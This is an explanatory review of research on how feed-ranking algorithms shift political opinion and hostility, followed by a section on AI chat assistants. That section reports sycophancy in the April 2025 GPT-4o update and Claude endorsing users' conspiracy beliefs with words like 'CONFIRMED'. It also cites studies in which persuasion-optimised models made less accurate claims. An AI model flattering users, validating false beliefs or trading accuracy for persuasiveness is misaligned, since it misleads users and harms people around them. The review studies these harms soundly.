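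## Effects on political opinion and social division

Researchers know much more about how feed ranking affects people's politics than about how it affects their health. Several teams have run experiments that changed only the order of people's feeds. Experiments in which people quit Facebook or Instagram can't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of the rest of the app.

These studies measure several outcomes. Issue polarisation is the distance between people's positions on policy. Affective polarisation is dislike of people who support the opposing party. Researchers usually measure this dislike with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the other side from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Partisanship is a person's attachment to a party. A feed might change a user's view of immigration without changing which party they support or how they feel about the other one.

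### Switching the algorithm off

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American presidential election. The researchers randomly moved some consenting users from ranked feeds to chronological ones for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram.

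*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that switching participants from a ranked to a chronological feed greatly changed what they saw. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, compared with 37% more for those with the chronological feed, so the switch cut daily use by about a fifth. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%, while uncivil posts fell from 3.2% to about 1.8%. Yet participants' political attitudes and knowledge did not measurably change. Guess and colleagues concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects", as quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds, Ourselves* (2023).

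Whether that is fair depends on what counts as modest. The economist Cunningham (2023) points out that the experiment could not reliably detect effects on affective polarisation smaller than about 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarisation in America rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, so 0.03 is roughly one year's rise. Participants answered the relevant questions an average of about six weeks into the experiment. An effect of that size would be trivial unless it kept growing.

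Cunningham guesses that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures, because it reaches everyone's friends and lasts for years. An effect 20 times the measured 0.03 would be 0.6, more than half of the 40-year rise. He still doubts that social media is the main cause. Polarisation was growing long before Facebook existed, between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the Americans least likely to be online, and other countries show no consistent trend.

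The experiment also reduced participants' exposure to algorithmic ranking less than it appears to have. Participants with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds Facebook ranked. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that these participants also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also rank content. One related Facebook experiment removed reshared posts and another cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, but neither changed polarisation.

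Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) challenged the study in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the comparison group's feed changed partway through the study. Using other data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and the emergency measures may explain a good part of that gap.

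The original researchers replied that their results applied only to the algorithm Facebook was using at the time and that their conclusions stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The editor of *Science*, which had published the study, thought it needed a prominent caveat but no correction.

The criticism is a strong objection to citing the study as evidence that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, but a weaker objection to the study's finding on attitudes. Most of the emergency measures seem to have been only days old in early November, six weeks into the experiment. But Meta has never published their exact dates, and Cunningham notes that Facebook had cut back partisan content before the experiment began.

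An experiment on Facebook's 2020 feed can't show how the current feed affects people, because the platform has changed since then. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

### Switching the algorithm on

Guess and colleagues tested the effect of removing a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of adding one, without X's help. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American X users through the polling company YouGov. X let users choose between a ranked "For You" feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. Of the participants, 76% were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

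The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one feed or the other for seven weeks and paid them a few dollars to do so. In all, 4,965 people completed the surveys before and after. About 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

This gave the researchers two experiments. Among people who started with the chronological feed, they compared 580 who switched to the ranked feed with 626 who stayed. Among those who started with the ranked feed, they compared 1,841 who switched to the chronological feed with 1,918 who stayed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

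| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | No significant change |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | No significant change |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | No significant change |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes | +0.12 (more conservative) | No significant change |
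| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No significant change | No significant change |
| Wellbeing | No significant change | No significant change |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. About 25% of people who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. However, the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

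#### How the effect outlasts the algorithm

To find out why only one of the switches mattered, Gauthier and colleagues compared the contents of the two feeds. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked one. Political activists wrote about 22% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27% in the ranked one, while the share of conservative posts was 15% in the chronological feed and 17% in the ranked one.

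Some users then followed the activists they had seen. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Users who switched became more likely to follow conservative activists but not liberal ones, even though the ranked feed promoted liberal activists nearly as strongly. Users' own reactions must therefore have mattered as well as the algorithm's choices.

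Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in their chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in participants' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher among those who had switched to the ranked feed than among those who had never switched. Someone who switched and later went back to the chronological feed would have kept seeing activists they had found through the algorithm.

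Someone who has used the ranked feed for years has probably already followed such accounts. If she switches the algorithm off, those accounts stay in her feed, so she has little reason to change her opinions back.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers randomly assigned feeds but not who followed activists, so they can't prove that following activists changed anyone's mind. They also had data on followed accounts for only about half the participants.

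The people who started with the chronological feed had chosen it, since X gives everyone the ranked feed by default. On average, they were older and better educated than other participants, and more of them used X for news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. People who choose a chronological feed may react more strongly to a ranked one. Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, so many of them had probably used the ranked feed before, and the experiment doesn't show how a newcomer would respond.

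### Why switching off can miss an effect

Suppose a ranked feed shifts people's opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in their first few weeks, and the shift lasts. Researchers then recruit 1,000 long-standing users and move half of them to a chronological feed. Both halves still have the original shift, so the difference between them is zero. The researchers could correctly conclude that switching the algorithm off had no effect, but not that the algorithm had never had one.

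Guess and colleagues studied people who were already using ranked feeds, so their result is open to this objection. It is good evidence that giving current users a chronological feed for three months won't change their politics, but poor evidence about how years of ranking had already affected them. The same mechanism might explain why deactivation experiments have sometimes found political effects, since people who leave a platform also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow.

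However, we would also expect the Meta study to find no effect if Facebook's ranking had never changed anyone's opinions. The objection makes the study less informative, but does not make it evidence of harm. It also does not show that ranking increases affective polarisation, which did not change on X even when people switched the algorithm on.

### Changing which posts rank highly

A switch between ranked and chronological feeds changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only the position of hostile political posts. Their browser extension intercepted X's ranked feed, used a language model to find these posts, and moved them before the user saw them.

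The language model checked political posts for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

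In the summer of 2024, before the presidential election, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the experiment. After three days with their normal feeds, some spent a week with hostile posts moved much further down, and others spent a week with extra hostile posts near the top. Each group had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

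Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares the two-degree improvement with three years of change in the American population. The comparison is accurate but makes a small effect sound large, since Americans' feelings change by less than a degree a year. The estimates are also imprecise. For the group with fewer hostile posts, the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects most compatible with the data, runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The effects were about equally large in both groups, although one saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other only 23% more, which is hard to explain if the effect depends on the number of hostile posts.

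Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. That survey came the day after the experiment ended, so we don't know how long the warmer feelings lasted. The participants all used X on a computer and regularly saw political posts, and they may be easier to affect than most users.

Piccardi and colleagues compared X's ranked feed with altered versions of it, so they showed that hostile posts can make people more hostile, but not that X's ranking makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing that in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, for each of 806 American Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown and the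 ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet without knowing which feed it came from.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. These are reactions to single tweets and may fade within minutes, which could explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation on the same platform a few months later.

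For each tweet, Milli and colleagues also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. This is some of the best field evidence that clicks are a poor guide to what people want. It also gives some support to the charge that a feed which has learned to promote outrage manipulates people.

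The table brings the experiments together.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Participants | Feelings towards the other party | Other political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked feed switched off, or left on | Over 20,000 on each app | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Ranked feed switched on, or left off | 1,206 | No detectable change | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
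| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Ranked feed switched off, or left on | 3,759 | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | Ranked feed with fewer hostile posts, or unchanged | 727 | 2.1 degrees warmer | Not the main test |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | Ranked feed with more hostile posts, or unchanged | 529 | 2.5 degrees colder | Not the main test |
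| Milli and colleagues, Twitter, 2023 | Single tweets from the ranked and chronological feeds | 806 | 0.17 standard deviations worse after reading ranked tweets | Not tested |

### What ranking teaches people to post

These experiments can't detect changes in what everybody posts, so researchers have studied those separately. People seem to learn from the responses they get. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People who got more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet were more likely to express outrage later. In experiments where the researchers controlled the feedback, people again learned to express more outrage when it earned approval. Users also copied the level of outrage that was normal in their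 network. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* reports that how often people get likes affects how soon they post again.

Likes come from other people, so some of this learning would happen even without a ranking algorithm. But the feedback loop strengthens it, as it seems to have done for Cesar in São Paulo.

Readers may then misjudge one another. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people who had just tweeted to report how outraged they felt, and asked others to judge this from the tweets. The readers consistently overestimated the writers' outrage. A feed full of such tweets could convince someone that her opponents hate her, even if most of them are only mildly annoyed.

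Facebook is the best-known example of a company changing these incentives. Its early algorithm optimised for clicks, likes, comments and time on the site, according to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported from leaked documents that the new formula gave a like one point and a substantial comment 30. Arguments produce a lot of comments, so posts that started them could score highly. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts more sensational to suit the formula. One Polish party told the company that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

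This is good evidence of what Facebook knew, which bears on whether it could have foreseen the harm. It is weaker evidence of what the change did, because a party that wants to run a negative campaign has a reason to blame the algorithm, and nobody compared its posts with those of similar parties on a platform whose formula hadn't changed. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, which is true but doesn't show that its formula made no difference.

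### YouTube and radicalisation

Researchers who looked for evidence that YouTube's ranking leads ordinary viewers step by step to extremist videos have mostly not found it. Milli and colleagues explain that people often reach extreme channels through links on other sites or because they already subscribe. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) followed the browsing of 1,181 Americans and found that the audience for extremist channels was small and consisted mainly of people who already had strong racial or gender resentment. YouTube rarely recommended these channels to anyone else.

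Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to separate the effect of users' choices from that of YouTube's algorithm. Each account first watched the same videos as a real person. Some accounts then kept copying that person, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than those that copied the person, especially if the person had watched a lot of partisan material.

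These studies are strong evidence against the claim that YouTube now routinely radicalises people. They are weaker evidence about its past, because YouTube changed its system in 2019 to recommend fewer borderline videos, and much of the careful research came later. Subscriptions also may not be purely the viewer's own choice. On X, the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, and YouTube could similarly have recommended a channel years before a study began.

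The findings are also about politics, so they don't show whether a video app leads a teenager from workout videos to starvation diaries. A recommendation system might treat politics and dieting quite differently.

### When a changed opinion is a harm

A change in opinion, like a change in what someone wants, isn't automatically a harm, and a shift towards conservative views is no worse in itself than a shift towards liberal ones. A fair objection to the result on X would apply equally if the feed had made people more supportive of Ukraine and the prosecution of Trump.

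The chronological feed isn't a neutral standard either, because it mostly shows people posts from accounts they have already chosen. Some participants who switched to the ranked feed may have seen good arguments for the first time and changed their minds for good reasons. Critics of the ranked feed therefore need an objection that doesn't depend on which political side gained support.

One such complaint is that the feed misleads people, but the evidence that ranking itself spreads false beliefs is weak. Gauthier and colleagues measured attitudes, so their results can't show whether someone who turned against President Zelensky was misled by an invented story or informed by an accurate report. The large fall in posts from news organisations is a reason for concern, since activists rarely check facts as carefully as reporters do. But on Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed contained more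 untrustworthy content than the ranked one, and neither feed changed what people knew.

The complaint about hostility is better supported. Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts make people colder towards their political opponents, and Milli and colleagues showed that Twitter's ranking selected more of these posts. Hostility can also hurt people who never use the app, such as a woman whose neighbours stop speaking to her because of how she votes. But the measured effect was two degrees on a feeling thermometer, which is much milder than that. Disliking a party is also sometimes reasonable, such as when a voter learns that it wants to jail its critics.

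The third complaint is about the power of one company, which controlled the feed's settings for tens of millions of Americans. In 2023 X's users could see that they were using a ranked feed, but they had no easy way to learn that it showed them fewer than half as many news posts, or that it might change their views. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, points out that many of X's users are journalists and politicians, so the platform's influence reaches people who have never opened the app.

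X may not have intended the effect. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in the same article, thinks it was probably a by-product of ranking for engagement at a time when the most engaging political posts were conservative. That fits an earlier study, which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. But an owner who knows that a feed can shift political opinion could use it to do so deliberately, and users would find it hard to tell.

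Benn and Lazar's structural objection, which is about power, fits the X results best because it applies whichever way opinion moves. A company can solve the other two problems, falsehood and hostility, by ranking posts differently, but that one company would still decide what millions of people read about politics.

### Designing a less divisive feed

These experiments give little support to chronological feeds, which critics of ranking often recommend. A chronological feed on Facebook reduced incivility, increased untrustworthy content and left attitudes unchanged. On X, it didn't reverse the shift that the ranked feed had apparently caused.

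Moving hostile posts down looks more promising. It improved people's feelings about their political opponents, worked about equally well for both parties and did not require deleting any posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship.

Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant loss of engagement, which might make the change acceptable to companies. But people who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the comparison group, and they also liked fewer posts. The experiment was too small to show whether those differences were due to chance, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would care about a much smaller loss.

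Someone must also decide what counts as hostile. One of the eight features is opposition to bipartisanship, but a voter can have good reasons to think her party should refuse to compromise. A post needs four features to count as hostile, which protects most such posts. Even so, a company that applied this rule to everyone would gain another hidden power over political speech.

Letting users decide how their feeds are ranked would reduce that problem. The researchers have published their code, and Stanford University suggests that people could eventually have this control. However, the users who most enjoy hostile posts are probably the least likely to choose to see fewer of them.

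Asking people what they want to see has a similar drawback. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by how much the user wanted to see them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents. It contained about as much hostility towards those opponents as the engagement-based feed did. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. This suggests that companies could combine users' wishes with a modest rule against hostility, though a real feed can choose from thousands of tweets rather than 20.

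Facebook's emergency measures show that a large platform can make such changes quickly. The measures seem to have reduced the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources, but Facebook reversed them by March 2021. Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who say the company did this for the sake of growth. A platform's designers can't easily argue that a harm was unavoidable if they knew how to reduce it.

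None of these designs would undo the effect that years of ranking may have had on which accounts people follow. A platform could show users which accounts they first found through recommendations and ask whether they still want to follow them. Researchers could test this by showing the reminder to a random group of users, then comparing their follows and opinions with other users' a few months later.

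## Flattery and dependence in AI chat assistants

AI chat assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, write their own replies, while a feed can only show what other people have posted. Training an assistant on users' approval therefore changes what it writes. One common result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Sycophancy mostly does harm indirectly. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she walked out of her sister's wedding after an argument, and it replies that she was right to put herself first. She presses the thumbs-up button. The company uses ratings like hers in training, so later versions give more answers of this kind. The woman doesn't apologise, and her sister, who may never have used the assistant, loses touch with her.

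### How approval becomes agreement

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several signals into the score, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each signal shapes how the assistant behaves, much as X's weights shape its feed.

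An invented example shows how a flattering reply can score higher than a frank one. Suppose the score is an expert's rating of the reply plus *w* times the chance of a thumbs-up. A frank reply to the woman is rated 0.8 and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one is rated 0.6 and has an 80% chance. If *w* is 0.5, the frank reply scores 1.05 and the flattering one 1.00. If *w* is 1, the frank reply scores 1.3 and the flattering one 1.4. The flattering reply scores higher whenever *w* is above two-thirds, although nobody at the company has decided that flattery is good.

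### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the model became more sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the assistant's memory, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

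Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It gave more weight to the users' ratings than to the testers' concerns and finished releasing the update on 25 April.

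The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the assistant's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The episode is unusually good evidence that a company could have foreseen a harm and avoided it. The testers had doubts, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had shown in 2023 that training on human ratings can encourage sycophancy. But OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and outsiders can't check which change mattered most. OpenAI also published nothing about what users did after reading the flattering replies, so we need other evidence to know whether such replies harm anyone.

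### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models almost 11,600 prompts. When people asked for ordinary advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases. The models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

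Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that took an explicit side when they calculated the rates for the advice questions and for a set of 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible acts. The typical model took a side on 1,432 of the harmful statements, and models endorsed 47% of those on average, so endorsements made up only about a tenth of all replies to these statements. A model that disagrees with Reddit users also isn't always flattering the person asking. The tests ran between March and August 2025, and companies have released several generations of models since then.

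The experiments on people are more informative. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot either to approve or disapprove of the user's conduct. On a seven-point scale, people with the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than people with the disapproving one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In related experiments with invented quarrels, neither using a colder tone nor labelling the reply as AI-written reduced these effects.

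People also rated the approving chatbot's replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The paper's title mentions "dependence", but the evidence for this is weak because it is based on such stated intentions after one conversation.

A bigger problem is that the experiment compared the flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, not a neutral one. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 version of the paper, the disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". If it made people feel guiltier than they had before, that would explain part of the one-point gap. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

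Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, which gave several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. The scolding may therefore explain part of Cheng's results, though the two teams measured different things.

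Ibrahim and colleagues did find effects over a longer period. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to take their problems to it instead of to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people as before. The researchers think easy understanding from a machine makes ordinary friends seem worse by comparison. The drop in satisfaction is small, but the study lasted only three weeks.

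### Companions and loneliness

Some people use chatbots as friends. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third said they had an AI companion, and those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

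The survey can't show that AI companions make people lonely, because lonely people have more reason to want one. In a group of 1,000 young people, 200 of them lonely, 100 of the lonely and 230 of the rest might have a companion. About 30% of companion users would then be lonely, compared with about 15% of everyone else. Users would be twice as likely to be lonely even if companions had no effect on loneliness, because lonely people were more likely to choose one. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also make someone both lonely and more likely to talk to a chatbot.

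Randomised trials avoid this problem only for the factors they randomise. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open conversations, but let them choose how long to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. Those who used it for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for differences at the start.

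This finding doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness, because participants chose how long to chat, the same weakness as in Gallup's finding. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of it. On average, loneliness fell slightly during the trial, and so did time with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

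In a trial from the summer of 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random, and blocked 36 web addresses of AI services in their browsers (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Their mood and general wellbeing didn't detectably change, and they worked about as many hours as the one-day group.

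Flattery probably isn't the main explanation, since 84% of participants mostly used ChatGPT to get things done. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. An assistant may therefore leave people lonelier by answering questions they would otherwise have asked each other. Each lost conversation is trivial, and people would be unlikely to notice the change.

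The result is still fragile because about 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who stood to earn a much larger bonus. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the study would have overstated the benefit of quitting. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for dropout, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. They also found that people who used AI for more hours a day gained no more from stopping, which is a reason to doubt that long hours explain the loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

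In other experiments, reported in 2026, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions reduce loneliness. The findings are compatible, because a chat can comfort someone in the moment and still replace a phone call that would have kept a friendship going.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments show how assistants can affect people, but not how often they do. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions looked for signs of these effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), calls a person disempowered if their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had an AI model read the conversations and rate how far each one could have led to any of these.

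Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

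When Claude distorted a user's view of reality, it usually did so by agreeing too readily, and seldom by inventing facts. In some conversations it used words like "CONFIRMED" to endorse a user's belief that relatives or government agents were conspiring against them. In others it wrote messages to partners or relatives for users, who sent them and then expressed regret with comments such as "it wasn't me".

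Users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. When users showed signs of having acted against their own values, their ratings were well below average, often because they regretted it. But when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were above average. A company that relies on these ratings can therefore detect harms that users notice, but it may also reward harms that go unnoticed.

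Anthropic also tested a preference model, a program used in training that scores replies by predicting which ones people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and picked those the preference model scored highest. This didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. Training on such scores may not make the problem worse, but it can't be relied on to fix it.

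The study has limits. Anthropic was examining its own product with its own model, which sometimes misclassified conversations. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't tell whether a man who believed he was being followed had believed it for years. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common during 2025 among the chats that users rated, but the researchers couldn't say whether this was because Claude had changed or because different people had started sending ratings.

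### Changing people's minds

An assistant can also lead people away from what they already think. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The models were told to argue for a particular side. With only a basic instruction to be persuasive, they shifted opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

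The table shows how much several changes added to this.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, with GPT-4o | 2.9 |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a program trained to predict persuasion, for open-source models | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

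Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims in a conversation, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Nobody had told the models to mislead people. The inaccuracy was a side effect of selecting for persuasiveness, just as flattery is a side effect of selecting for approval.

The participants were paid and had agreed to a political discussion, and voters may not spend nine minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now does better than skilled human persuaders.

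The same ability can correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, more than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 responded to the specific evidence they gave for it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is some of the best evidence in favour of assistants, because many people had thought that argument could not change such believers' minds. It also shows that an assistant can contradict people and still persuade them.

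### How assistants differ from feeds

A company's responsibility is easier to establish for an assistant than for a feed. The company can point to the person who posted a starvation diary that its feed promoted, but its own product generated the words if an assistant told a woman she was right to leave the wedding. In America, this also makes it harder for the company to invoke Section 230, which covers only other people's posts.

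An assistant's influence is also more personal, because the assistant replies to the user's own account of her quarrel. It can flatter her without a detailed profile, since she usually reveals what she hopes to hear when she asks her question. The small effect of personal data in Hackenburg's experiments is therefore only slightly reassuring. Those experiments tested political arguments, which may work on most people in similar ways, whereas flattery has to match what the user already thinks.

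The best defence of assistants is that users ask for what they get. The woman asked for an opinion on the wedding, whereas nobody searches for outrage in that way. Adults who want comfort are entitled to look for it, and many prefer a chatbot that flatters them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to.

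But many people who ask for advice don't know that they are being flattered. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Their consent to its advice was no better informed than that of a patient whose doctor has misdescribed the treatment. And even if the woman knew she was being flattered, her sister never agreed to it.

### Reducing sycophancy

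After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release. It also promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if users rated the model well. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Anthropic's researchers have published the instructions they used to detect disempowerment, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own assistants.

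A company that removes flattery from its assistant may lose customers to one that doesn't, just as a platform may if it stops trying to maximise engagement. Many users disliked GPT-5's cooler manner and asked for GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Some of those users had good reasons, since an assistant can be warm without flattering, and a cold one can also give bad advice. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces probably won't solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require audits for sycophancy before release.

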